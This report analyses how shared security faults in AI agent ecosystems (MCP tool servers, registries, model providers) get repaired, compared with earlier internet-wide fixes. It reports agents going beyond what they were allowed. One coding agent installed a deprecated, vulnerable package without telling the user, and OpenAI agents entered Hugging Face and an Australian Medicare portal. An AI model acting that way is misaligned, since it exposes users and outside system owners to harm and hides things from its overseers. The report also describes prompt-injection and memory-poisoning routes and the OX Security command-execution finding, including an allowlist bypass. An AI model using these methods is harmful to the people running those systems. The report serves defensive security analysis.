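Governments have set dates for both parts of the migration. The US dates come from a White House executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), and the other dates come from Help Net Security.

| Who or what the date covers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The most sensitive US federal systems, key exchange | 31 December 2030 |
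| The most sensitive US federal systems, signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| US federal contractors, under a rule still to be written | 31 December 2030 |
| Two common older types of key, in draft US guidance | Discouraged after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| High-risk systems in the European Union | 2030 |
| Most other systems in the European Union | 2035 |

Officials can postpone these dates, unlike 1 January 2000, and old systems will keep working after the dates pass. The executive order also sets no migration deadline for privately owned power grids or hospitals. Goldberg and Voci point out that the order doesn't define "transition", so an agency could add the new method, leave the old one on and claim to have finished. They expect the contractor rule to have the widest effect, because vendors will sell the same products to everyone else.

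Chrome's deadline has more immediate consequences. On 3 December 2026, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* says visitors to an affected website will see a full-page warning. The replacement keys can still be of older types, so this is a stopgap rather than a move to post-quantum certificates.

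Browser makers used to allow much more time. Xataka's *Chrome da solo tres meses para retirar una pieza de los certificados* compares Chrome's 102 days' notice with the 13 months allowed for certificates issued by Symantec and the almost two and a half years allowed for the old SHA-1 signature method.

The shorter notice may be enough because certificates expire. About a quarter of unexpired certificates depend on an affected key, but more than 99% of those will expire before the deadline, according to El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas*. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, expects most websites to get a suitable replacement at their next renewal without noticing. But a certificate authority that issues 90-day certificates must switch keys by 15 December, or some of its certificates will still be valid when Chrome stops accepting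 them.

Each certificate has its own fixed expiry date, so a forgotten one stops working within months, whereas a forgotten web server can run for years after its vendor stops supporting it.

### What the comparison can't separate

The table covers only six repairs, but its seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways. All six are well-known cases whose outcomes were clear before anyone scored them, which makes it easy to find conditions that seem to fit. Researchers are also less likely to study repairs that caused no trouble.

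The conditions also tend to occur together. Y2K is the only one of the six cases with a fixed date of failure, but system owners also had a strong stand-alone benefit from fixing it and an exaggerated fear of failure. A fix that works without others adopting it is more likely to be worth its cost to a lone adopter, so we can't tell from the table which of those two conditions matters more. None of the six cases had a gatekeeper that most owners depended on. The list of conditions also leaves out agreement on a fix, which seems to have mattered for post-quantum cryptography.

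Comparisons within a single repair give better evidence, because the fault and the fix stay the same. They isolate the reachability of owners best, particularly where someone can make the change on the owners' behalf:

- Amazon turned on IPv6 for its CloudFront customers, and most of their sites were ready for it. Hardly any were at its storage service, where customers had to make the change themselves.
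- China's registry got most routes signed within months by publishing records for the main providers. Indonesia's registry had to persuade its members, which took years.
- Cloudflare's automatic tests moved hundreds of thousands of domains to post-quantum connections that their owners could already have chosen.

Routing shows that being able to message owners achieves much less than being able to make the change for them. These comparisons are imperfect, because making the change for owners also spares them most of the work.

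The evidence that gatekeepers speed up fixes is less complete. Domain owners rushed to add DMARC records after Google and Yahoo changed their rules, even though neither the fix nor its price had changed. But it isn't clear what share of bulk senders acted. Chrome's March 2027 deadline should provide clearer evidence, since anyone can use the public logs to count how many certificates still depend on the old keys.

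## Who can change what in an agent ecosystem?

Several of the repairs were fastest where one party could make the change for thousands of owners at once. Whether anyone can do this for AI agents depends on which part is faulty, because half a dozen organisations can each control some of the software that a single task runs through.

### One booking and its owners

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) uses a flight booking to show how the parts work together. Suppose a small company gives its staff a travel assistant, and an employee asks it for a flight from London to New York next week.

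1. The assistant asks its tool servers what tools they offer. A tool server is a program that connects agents to something else, in this case an airline booking system. It describes each tool in ordinary language.
2. The assistant sends the employee's request and the tool descriptions to an AI model.
3. The model replies with a tool call, such as a flight search with the cities and dates filled in.
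4. The assistant passes the call to the tool server, which runs the search and returns the flights.
5. The assistant sends the results back to the model, which may call another tool to reserve a seat or pay.
6. When the model makes no more tool calls, the assistant shows its answer to the employee.

The company probably wrote very little of this. An AI company runs the model, and the code that repeats steps 2 to 5 usually comes from an agent framework, a ready-made library for building agents. The airline or a stranger may have written the tool server, and the company may have found it in a registry, a public list of servers.

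| Part | Who can change it | How a change reaches running agents | Who is left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The company that runs it | With the next request | Operators on an older version, until the company retires it |
| Downloaded model | Each operator with a copy | The operator installs a new file | Everyone who keeps the old file |
| Agent framework | Its developers | Each operator upgrades its agents | Agents that nobody maintains |
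| Protocol | Its maintainers | Developers update clients and servers, then operators install them | Clients and servers that nobody updates |
| Remote tool server | Whoever runs it | With the next call | None of that server's users |
| Local tool server | Its author, by publishing a new version | Each user installs it | Users of old versions and of other people's copies |
| Registry entry | The server's author and the registry | When someone next looks up the server | People who have already installed it |
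| Instructions and permissions | The company that deploys the agent | When the company changes its settings | Other companies with the same bad settings |

The company deploying an agent can sometimes contain a fault that it can't repair. Tool servers that run on a user's machine normally have all of the user's access. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restricts which files, network addresses and passwords a server can use, without changing the server. The system added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. It can also write the lists of permissions itself, and developers who reviewed the lists for their own servers found 80.9% of them correct. A company benefits from such limits even if nobody else adopts them, but they can't stop a server from misusing access that it needs for its job.

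### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. If the provider finds that the model follows malicious instructions too readily, it can retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs, and every operator gets the change without doing anything. Providers often let operators stay on a dated version so that their agents don't start behaving differently overnight. Those operators miss the improvement for a while, but the provider decides when to shut down the old version. OpenSSL's developers had no comparable way to end the use of the version with Heartbleed. However, a provider's bad change reaches all operators just as quickly as a good one.

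A model's weights are the numbers that result from its training. Some developers publish them, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it without contacting the developer again. The developer can release a corrected model and delete the old one from its website, but it can't alter or recall the copies, and it usually doesn't know who has them. Many operators train their copies further for their own purposes and share the results under new names. Before moving to the corrected model, each of them would have to repeat that training and test the result.

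Some operators rent an open-weight model from a cloud company instead of running it themselves. The cloud company can then replace the model for all its customers at once.

Replacing an agent's model, even instantly, does not repair the agent's long-term memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious web page can plant false information in that memory and influence the agent's behaviour weeks later. If the company deploying the agent stores the memory, that company has to find and delete the false entry itself.

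### Remote and local tool servers

The owner of a remote server can repair it for all its users at once, but can also change what it does without asking them. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry that had more than one version in August 2026. Of these, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. MCP does not notify existing users of such a move. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

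About two in five of the 8,900 servers had changed their description or destination without changing any identifier. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, and many were presumably harmless. The registry doesn't record the tools themselves, so it doesn't show when what a tool does has changed.

A local server is usually a package that the user downloads from npm or PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python code. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that such a server runs on the user's own machine and outsiders can't reach it over the network. Its author therefore can't repair it there and has to publish a new version, which each user must install or have a program install automatically. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers routinely clone open-source servers and run the clones. A clone of a faulty server stays faulty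 until its new owner copies the fix across.

### Who governs MCP

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 and handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) names Den Delimarsky and David Soria Parra, one of the protocol's inventors, as lead maintainers.

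Contributors to the Model Context Protocol propose changes in numbered documents, which working groups review. Under rules introduced with the July 2026 version, a proposal to change the standard can't become final until the project has a test for it, according to the release candidate's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers published the release candidate on 21 May and the final version on 28 July, which gave developers about ten weeks to try the candidate.

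Like the IETF, the maintainers write a standard but don't run other people's systems. They influence those systems most directly through official software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build clients and servers. The SDKs for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new version on the day of its release, and the Rust SDK had beta support. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that day that support in Claude was still rolling out.

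A fix to a kit reaches a server only when the server's owner rebuilds it with the new version. The main kits are downloaded almost half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. That is more than 20,000 downloads for every server in the official registry, so many of them are probably automatic rebuilds, as with Log4j. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many owners have upgraded.

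The July version also requires the maintainers to wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before they remove it from the standard. The Model Context Protocol (2025) documentation allows some removals to happen faster, with a minimum of 90 days. Neither period limits how quickly someone can patch a mistake in a particular server.

### How old and new versions work together

MCP versions are named by date. Before July 2026, a client opened a session by requesting a version, and the server replied with the version it would use. If a client requested the November 2025 version from a server that had only the June 2025 one, the two could work together only if the client also supported the June version.

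The July 2026 version drops this opening exchange, and each request carries its own version number instead. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) points out that a server on the new version must not reject a request because the exchange is missing. But a server that supports only the older versions still expects it, so a client must support both methods to reach every server, much as early IPv6 adopters had to run two protocols.

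Supporting both versions is much easier than it was with IPv6, because it takes extra code rather than scarce addresses, and the kits can supply the code. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reports that the Ruby kit passed every test for both versions that the project scores.

Some operators gain more from upgrading than others. Under the old rules, a busy remote server had to store each client's session, and the client's later requests had to go to the same machine or one that shared its records. Under the new rules, any machine can answer any request, which makes a large service simpler and cheaper to run. The operator gets the full saving only after dropping the old method, so it depends on clients upgrading too. Someone running a local server on one laptop never had this problem and gains almost nothing.

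### What happened to an older feature

MCP has already replaced one of its methods for carrying messages between a client and a remote server. The original method, HTTP+SSE, kept a channel open from the server to the client. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates the replacement, Streamable HTTP, to the March 2025 version of MCP. The maintainers didn't formally deprecate HTTP+SSE until July 2026, and they then gave users another year to stop using it.

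In August 2026, Kraishan found 308 servers that still declared the old method, about 2% of the 14,353 whose code he could examine. The share among remote servers is higher, because most entries in the registry have no remote address. The registry's records begin in September 2025, so the owners listed all 308 after the replacement came out. Some servers may be much older than their listings.

Kraishan's scanner flagged a serious security weakness in 44% of these servers, compared with 12% of those that declared the newer method. The scanner raises many false alarms, but the gap is large. Owners who are slow to change protocols may also be slow to fix other things.

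Moving early could also mean redoing work. The November 2025 version added a message that let a server tell a client that the user had finished a step elsewhere, such as on a web page. The next version, eight months later, removed it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. Anyone who had built on that message had to rewrite their code. The new policy should make such removals rarer, but this one still gives cautious operators a reason to wait.

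The evidence on adoption by version predates the July release. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports that the servers Censys could reach in April were heavily skewed towards the version that was then the latest. This may overstate how much that version was used. Under the old opening exchange, a server that supported several versions replied with whichever one the client requested, so a scanner that requested the newest would find it even where ordinary clients used an older one.

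### Agents that call other agents

The travel assistant might also hand part of the trip to a hotel chain's agent. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for such exchanges, which Google introduced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June. Each agent publishes a file called an agent card, which lists the agent's capabilities, its address and the protocol version it supports. The calling agent reads the card and must support a matching version.

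As with MCP, A2A's maintainers can publish a new version, but each agent's operator decides when to install it. The travel company also doesn't control the hotel chain's model, framework or tool servers, and the agent card doesn't have to list them.

### How many tool servers are there?

Nobody has a complete list of tool servers, and the published counts differ by a factor of a hundred. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected entries from five registries and npm. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, searched GitHub. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) starts with listings from nine registries, while Censys and Padilla looked for running servers.

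| What the figure counts | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source servers in an early audit | 2025 | 1,899 |
| Entries in five registries and npm | June and July 2025 | 67,057 |
| Services that Censys could reach on the Internet | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 |
| GitHub projects related to MCP, after filtering | June 2026 | 33,319 |
| Running servers that Padilla confirmed | July 2026 | 640 |
| Servers in the official registry | August 2026 | 21,643 |
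| Listings from nine registries | Published October 2026 | 21,097 |

Censys had started scanning only four days before its count. By 6 May it had found over 21,000 services, but the increase probably came more from better scanning than from new servers. Padilla got a much smaller number because he gathered addresses from public sources and kept only those that answered as MCP servers. The GitHub figure includes programs that use MCP but aren't servers.

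Registry entries can also overstate how much software is in use. *My Credentials, Please* describes an attempt to start 7,222 local open-source servers, which worked for 86% of the Python servers but only 12% of the Rust servers. A server may fail to start because it needs a password or extra setup, so these failures don't show that the owners had abandoned their servers.

Hasan and colleagues' audit of 1,899 servers covered 343 official ones and 1,556 from the wider community, according to Muth and Margraf's summary in *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026). The auditors used software to inspect the code without running it, and found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers. Chidambaram and colleagues note that only 583 of the projects had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like".

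The 7.2% is hard to compare with other results. Kumar and colleagues used different tools and a broader definition, and found at least one weakness in 86% of 222 servers. When Kraishan checked a sample of his own scanner's warnings by hand, only 56% were real.

However, the ecosystem clearly has a long tail of small or little-known projects. Chidambaram and colleagues found 131,727 active GitHub projects that contained code and matched their search. Three-quarters of these had fewer than three stars, fewer than three contributors and fewer than 50 recorded changes. Half of the servers that Kraishan examined in the official registry had no stars.

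So far this long tail is young. The typical project in Kraishan's census had been updated 16 days earlier, so its owner was probably still around to install a fix. Of the 464 remote servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of tests, 41.6% were gone three days later, though some may only have been offline for a while. A remote server whose owner stops paying for hosting can't stay faulty for ten years, as a router can, but a forgotten local server can last as long as the machine it runs on.

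### Who could turn a faulty part away?

The companies behind popular assistants could refuse to connect to tool servers that lack a fix. Anthropic lists over 950 servers in Claude's directory and says millions of people use them every day, so the owner of a listed server could lose many users. But a developer who builds an agent with an open-source framework can connect it to any server, whatever Anthropic decides. The protocol's July release didn't force owners to act either, since the features it deprecated will keep working for at least a year.

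Cloud platforms could set conditions for the servers they host. Bloomberry (2026), a company blog and so a weak source, estimates that a quarter of MCP servers sit behind Cloudflare's network. Padilla names five other platforms where developers often host servers, including Vercel and Railway. These platforms give a server a public address without requiring it to check who is calling. Of the servers he tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, the standard way to check callers. A platform that required such a check could affect many owners with one rule, though some might move elsewhere.

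Registries could refuse to list unsafe servers. Errico and colleagues report that the official MCP registry required only proof that the author controlled the code's GitHub page or a web domain, and didn't review the code. The registry also seems to remove few outdated listings, since 2,548 of the servers in Kraishan's census pointed to code that was no longer there. Kraishan suggests requiring users to consent again when a server moves to a different host. As with Log4j, removing a server from the registry, npm or PyPI wouldn't repair the copies already in use.

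App stores have less influence. Apple or Google could reject an assistant's phone app, but the model and the remote tool servers run elsewhere, and their owners can change them without submitting anything to the store.

A company can also act as gatekeeper for its own staff. Since July 2026, a request to call a tool on a remote server has had to include the tool's name where network equipment can easily read it. A company that sends its agents' traffic through one gateway can therefore block a faulty tool for everyone at once. Calls to a local server don't pass through the gateway, because they never leave the employee's machine.

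Governments can act against model providers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider of a hosted model could comply by cutting off its European customers. The developer of an open-weight model could stop offering the download, but operators would still have their copies. These powers apply to model providers, so the Commission couldn't use them against the author of a faulty tool server.

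## How have shared faults in agent ecosystems been handled so far?

The most disputed shared fault in agent software is the way MCP clients start tool servers on a user's machine. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (April 2026) describes it as a critical flaw at the core of the protocol. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected. Both sides agree about what the software does, but the repair stalled because they disagreed about whether it needed fixing and who should fix it.

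### How a setting becomes a command

A local tool server is a program that the MCP client starts itself. The client's settings name the program and its options, and the client and server then exchange messages through the server's standard input and output (stdio). The official software kits run whatever command the settings contain. They do so before finding out whether the program is an MCP server, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author also promotes his own security tool.

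People who set up a server on their own laptop want the client to do this. The behavior becomes dangerous when a product lets someone else influence the settings. Suppose a firm runs an agent-building program on its web server, and staff add tools by filling in a form. If the program passes their entries straight to the kit, anyone who can reach the form can run software on the firm's server.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes this weakness in several agent-building products. Coding assistants can have it too, if a malicious web page can get them to change their own settings. The assistant Windsurf made such changes without the user's approval. Its competitors asked for approval first, though a user may approve a change without knowing what it does.

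### What the exposure figures measure

OX Security gives three headline figures: more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable copies in total.

The download figure seems to be the sum of three packages' downloads. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for MCP's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM, which connects programs to many companies' models, and 22 million for FastMCP, a library for building tool servers. These add up to 152 million. But LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the Python kit, so one installation may count twice, and automatic rebuilds probably inflate all three numbers, as they do for Log4j.

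The figure of 7,000 servers comes from a Shodan search that returned 7,374. flyingpenguin describes them all as vulnerable, while OX Security, on its own page, calls them only publicly accessible. A publicly accessible server is not necessarily vulnerable, because it can answer requests from the Internet without letting strangers change its settings.

The 200,000 figure is an estimate, 27 times as large as the Shodan count, and OX Security doesn't explain on its page how it arrived at the number. The Censys count doesn't help check the estimate, because Censys counted reachable services without testing them for this weakness. Copies on private machines don't show up in Internet scans.

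OX Security also reports running commands on six live services, which is much better evidence that the weakness is real than any of the totals. The totals are poor evidence of how common it is, and the firm benefits from a large number because it sells tools that detect it. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, called the research well reported but thought the headline suggested a broader flaw than the technical finding supports.

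### Anthropic's reply

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to the firm's report, as quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how local servers work and added that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". When OX Security later said that it would publish its findings, Anthropic did not object. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic had issued no public statement and the only word it had put on record itself was "expected", so the fuller account of its position comes from OX Security.

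The protocol's maintainers take a similar view in public. As of July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the kits don't protect a client from a malicious local server, because a server can already run code once someone has started it. Operators who want to isolate a server have to do so themselves.

This policy deals with a malicious server or client. In OX Security's examples, the problem begins earlier, when an outsider can choose which program the client will start. The maintainers had warned about that as well, but left developers to guard against it. Cantina's *mcp stdio code execution risk* points out that MCP's own security guidance treats setting up a local server as a risk.

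### Should the protocol or its users carry the fix?

OX Security wants the fix in the official kits, so that every product built on them gets it. The current design puts the whole burden on developers, the firm told SecurityWeek, and with so many of them some are bound to get it wrong. flyingpenguin lists its four proposals:

- Clients would start only programs described in a manifest, a fixed description written in advance.
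- The kits would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before a client could run commands whose options change while it is in use.
- Marketplaces would require a signed security manifest from a verified developer.

The history of the fault supports the argument for a central fix. Other researchers had already reported the same weakness in at least five products during 2025 and 2026, each as a separate bug. Each time, a team had to find the problem, design a repair and test it, and that work did not help the next team.

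The maintainers also have a reasonable case. A client has to start local servers somehow, and only the product's developer knows whether the person filling in a form is a trusted administrator or a stranger. In *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, bdtechtalks summarises their main argument, which is that a standard meant for everyone should be flexible and put few restrictions on what developers build with it.

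The developers of Flowise, an agent-building product, did what Anthropic asks of developers by allowing only certain programs to run. OX Security got around the restriction by using options that the permitted programs accept. flyingpenguin takes this as proof that developers can't solve the problem in their own products. But the bypass also counts against OX Security's second proposal, since a list of blocked or permitted programs in the official kits could fail in the same way.

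Changing the kits would protect downstream products only after each product was rebuilt and each operator installed the new version, so OX Security's claim of instant protection is too optimistic. A central fix would still save a lot of design work, because the maintainers would correct ten official kits instead of leaving more than 200 affected projects to invent their own filters.

The "dangerous mode" looks like the best of the four proposals. A product that always starts the same server would keep working, while one that passes on users' entries would stop until its developer chose to switch the mode on, which some would no doubt do without thinking. The maintainers would receive the complaints about broken products, while most of the benefit would go to operators they never hear from. This may be one reason they preferred a warning.

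### Three patches and thirteen refusals

OX Security names 13 products and projects whose makers declined to treat what it reported as vulnerabilities. They include Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini-CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, and software from Amazon and NVIDIA. Some makers answered that their product exists to let users run code. Others run the code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an intruder away from other people's data. OX Security accepts that a sandbox protects this data, but notes that an intruder could still steal computing power.

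Makers of connecting software instead said that the developers who use it are responsible for their own security. FastMCP's maintainers pointed to the MCP specification, and LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, said the application's author was responsible. Each answer is defensible, but an application's author may leave the check to the operator, which may be a small firm with no programmers.

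OX Security obtained CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for ten products on its original list.

| Status that OX Security gives | Products |
|---|---|
| Patched | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
| Warning added | Upsonic |
| Reported, with no fix listed | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |

SecurityWeek gives a more favourable count, with over ten high and critical vulnerabilities patched. The two counts may cover different sets of flaws. OX Security's own pages are also inconsistent, because its advisory still listed every version of Bisheng as affected in August. An operator would have had to ask a product's developers whether it was safe.

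The difference between hosted and self-run software appears even within single products. DocsGPT and Letta both run a public website and offer the same software for others to install. By August, both had fixed their websites, but the advisory still listed the installable versions as affected. The GitLab flaw in October followed the same pattern.

### What had changed by late 2026

After OX Security's first report, the maintainers advised developers in their security documentation to use local servers with caution, but adopted none of the four proposals at that point. The new version of MCP in July brought larger changes, mostly for remote servers. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis by Akamai, an Internet security company. The analysis found that the new version removes several weaknesses in the protocol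 and makes OAuth 2.1 checks on callers compulsory, but also leaves developers with more to protect, such as the records that clients now hold between requests.

Kale (2026), who spent two years building agent systems with MCP, argues similarly in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July version moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run. If Kale is right, the maintainers were extending the approach that OX Security had criticised.

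In late August, a month after the release, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* still described the root cause as unaddressed. Its table listed the same patch status for all ten products as in April. That could mean that six of them had gone four months without a fix, or that nobody at OX Security had updated the table.

### Twenty-four recorded vulnerabilities

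*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reports a search of the CVE catalogue for "MCP", which found 119 records disclosed up to February 2026. Many concerned unrelated products with the same initials, and others were duplicates or incomplete. Of the 24 vulnerabilities that remained, 11 were in tool servers, eight in clients and five in software kits. Fourteen were critical and seven were high severity.

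In 18 of the 24 cases, the software passed on what it received without checking it properly. The researchers attribute only three to gaps in the protocol, which seems to support the view that developers should be responsible for the fix.

However, how a flaw is labelled depends on who labels it. The 24 include flaws in LibreChat and WeKnora, two applications that work with MCP. He and colleagues attribute both to poor checking by the application, and LibreChat's also to weak access control. OX Security lists both as results of MCP's design. Both descriptions are accurate, because the application failed to check a command that the protocol's kit would then run.

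He and his colleagues favour stricter rules in the protocol, because the same mistakes recur in unrelated projects. The maintainers do sometimes change an unsafe default, as they did in the official TypeScript kit. The kit has a protection that stops malicious websites from reaching tool servers on a visitor's machine, but it was originally off by default. Version 1.24.0 turned it on, and other projects got the protection when they updated the kit. This decision was easier than the one in the stdio dispute, because hardly any legitimate product needs to let unknown websites reach those servers.

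The collection doesn't show how quickly anyone installed these fixes. Twenty of the 24 records give only the year of disclosure, and none gives the time from report to patch. The collection also omits a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, an official testing tool, although the researchers mention it elsewhere in the same article. For another flaw in the TypeScript kit, they list version 1.25.1 as both affected and fixed, so an operator who followed their advice to install it couldn't be sure of being safe.

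### Archived servers that agents still install

Anthropic published a set of example tool servers in MCP's early days, and the maintainers archived some of them in May 2025. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that developers' coding agents kept installing the archived servers. Researchers at the security company Glow found four high-severity flaws in them. The worst, in a server that lets an agent use a web browser, allows an attacker to run any program on the developer's machine. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because nobody maintains the code any more. The researchers had seen no attacks by November.

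Users have downloaded the old packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Glow examined only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an old server, and in 98% of them the agent apparently took the old package's name from its model's training data. The 98% therefore doesn't measure how often installations go wrong. In one session, the agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

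The packages are also too popular to remove. Help Net Security explains that npm doesn't let owners withdraw a package if other public packages depend on it, if it has more than one owner, or if it was downloaded 300 times or more in the past week. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in one week. The rule protects people whose software would break, but it also prevents owners from withdrawing a dangerous package until almost nobody uses it.

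Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, described four groups who could act.

| Who could act | What they could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The packages' owners | Fix the flaws | They have stopped maintaining the code |
| Makers of coding agents | Refuse old packages, or warn the user | Covers only their own users |
| Makers of AI models | Update what the models know | Retraining is expensive |
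| Security companies | Check each action before the agent carries it out | Covers only their customers |

Cohen said that blocking the old packages in the harness, the program that runs a coding agent, "works only if every harness does it". This is too pessimistic. A maker that blocks them protects its own users even if no competitor follows, so it has no reason to wait. Cohen prefers checks by security companies, which is also what companies like Glow sell.

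The owners could help without maintaining the code indefinitely. They still control the package names, so they could presumably publish a final version that only directs users to the replacement. Working setups would break when they updated, as they did after DNS Flag Day, but users would learn they had been running abandoned software.

### Tracing failures from one company to another

Anyone can examine a faulty package, but when an agent enters another organisation's system, the victim can see the requests that arrived, while the company running the agent has the record of what the agent was doing and why. Someone has to connect these two sets of evidence before anyone can work out what to repair.

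Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed an attack on 16 July 2026. OpenAI identified its own agents as the source on 20 July, four days later. Tracing could take longer when one company builds an agent, another runs it and a third hosts it, because each might have to answer questions before the next could start looking. If four companies were involved and each took five days to reply, tracing would take almost three weeks.

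The Australian case took much longer. An OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. The two intervals aren't directly comparable, because the four days are counted from a public disclosure and the 84 days from the event itself. The dates also don't show how long OpenAI was unaware of what had happened, which better monitoring would shorten, or how long it knew without telling the government, which a legal deadline for telling victims would shorten.

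In ordinary patching, publishing the fix also tells operators that they have a problem. When an agent has entered someone else's system, fixing the agent doesn't alert that system's owner. OpenAI could correct the agent without the portal's owner learning which files it had opened, so notifying the victim has to be a separate task. Doing so embarrasses the company and mostly benefits the victim.

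Several weeks apart, Meta and Google disclosed breaches in tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. A contractor with several clients is well placed to spot a shared mistake, since it can ask all of them to check as soon as one reports a problem. Confidentiality agreements could prevent this, and a company that has just found a breach gains little by warning its competitors. Each company could choose when to publish, so the gap between the announcements doesn't prove that Irregular's clients learned of their problems weeks apart.

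Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's policy, maintainers who receive a report about one official kit check whether the other kits have the same problem, so that they can all release their fixes together. This is easier for them than for a contractor because they belong to one project and don't compete for customers.

### Fast repairs and missing records

Quick repairs often leave little public record. According to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026), the developers of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, fixed a critical flaw about a month after researchers reported it, but published no CVE or security advisory. A search of the CVE catalogue like the one by He and colleagues would therefore miss both the flaw and the quick response.

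Because of the silence, attackers had less reason to study the change, but users who postponed the update had no way of knowing that it was urgent. The DNS vendors in 2008 also withheld the details, but they told everyone to patch.

Companies that run their own software have even less need to publish. If a provider corrects a fault on its own servers before anyone notices, its customers have nothing to install. Invented numbers show how much this could distort the picture. Suppose agent software has 100 faults:

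| | Hosted by the provider | Run by separate operators | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Still unrepaired after a year | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Faults that become public | 5 | 40 | 45 |

Someone who studied only the public cases would find 10 of 45 unrepaired, or 22%, when the true share is 10%.

The people who report these faults also choose what to look for. OX Security, Glow and Pillar Security, whose researchers reported the OpenCode flaw, are all security companies, and a fault that nobody will fix makes a better story than one that a developer repaired in a week. Open-source products are probably overrepresented in the record because they are easier to inspect.

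Incidents between companies probably distort the record in the opposite direction. The public hears about an intrusion only if somebody notices it, traces it and decides to disclose it. An agent that opened files without damaging anything could easily go unnoticed, and a victim who did notice might blame a human intruder. The delays in the known cases may therefore be shorter than is typical, because nobody has traced the slowest cases yet.

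## Does it matter that the parts are AI agents?

The shared faults described so far were each in a specific part, such as a package that needed a patch or a protocol that lacked a check. AI agents can also fail together even when each one works as its vendor designed it, so nobody has a faulty part to fix. But AI can also write and install patches, which makes many ordinary repairs easier.

### A failure with no faulty part

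Suppose travel assistants from three vendors all use one airline's search service, which can answer 100 requests a second. Each vendor's agents need to make 30 searches a second, so the service can handle the total of 90. As a sensible precaution, all three vendors' agents send each search twice when the service is slow, in case one copy gets lost.

The service stalls for a moment. The agents all start sending two copies of each request, so the load doubles to 180 requests a second, but the service can answer only 100. The overload keeps the service slow, so the agents go on sending two copies long after the stall has ended.

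No vendor can reproduce the failure with its own agents alone. They would send at most 60 requests a second, so the service would catch up and they would go back to sending single copies. Changing one vendor's agents doesn't help much. The table assumes that the service answers a random 100 requests each second and that a search succeeds if at least one copy gets an answer.

| Vendors that stop sending second copies | Requests per second | Success rate for vendors that stopped | Success rate for the others | Searches completed per second |
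|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | – | 80% | 72 |
| One | 150 | 67% | 89% | 73 |
| Two | 120 | 83% | 97% | 79 |
| All three | 90 | 100% | – | 90 |

The first vendor to stop makes its own product worse, because its competitors' agents take nearly all the capacity it gives up. A vendor benefits from stopping only if both of its competitors have stopped, so this is a stag hunt. The vendors may not know that, since each sees only its own traffic and the airline's slow responses.

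The airline is better placed to end the failure because all the requests pass through its service, where it could refuse duplicates from everyone. Sellers whose agents react to each other's prices on separate websites have no shared service where the failure could be stopped this way.

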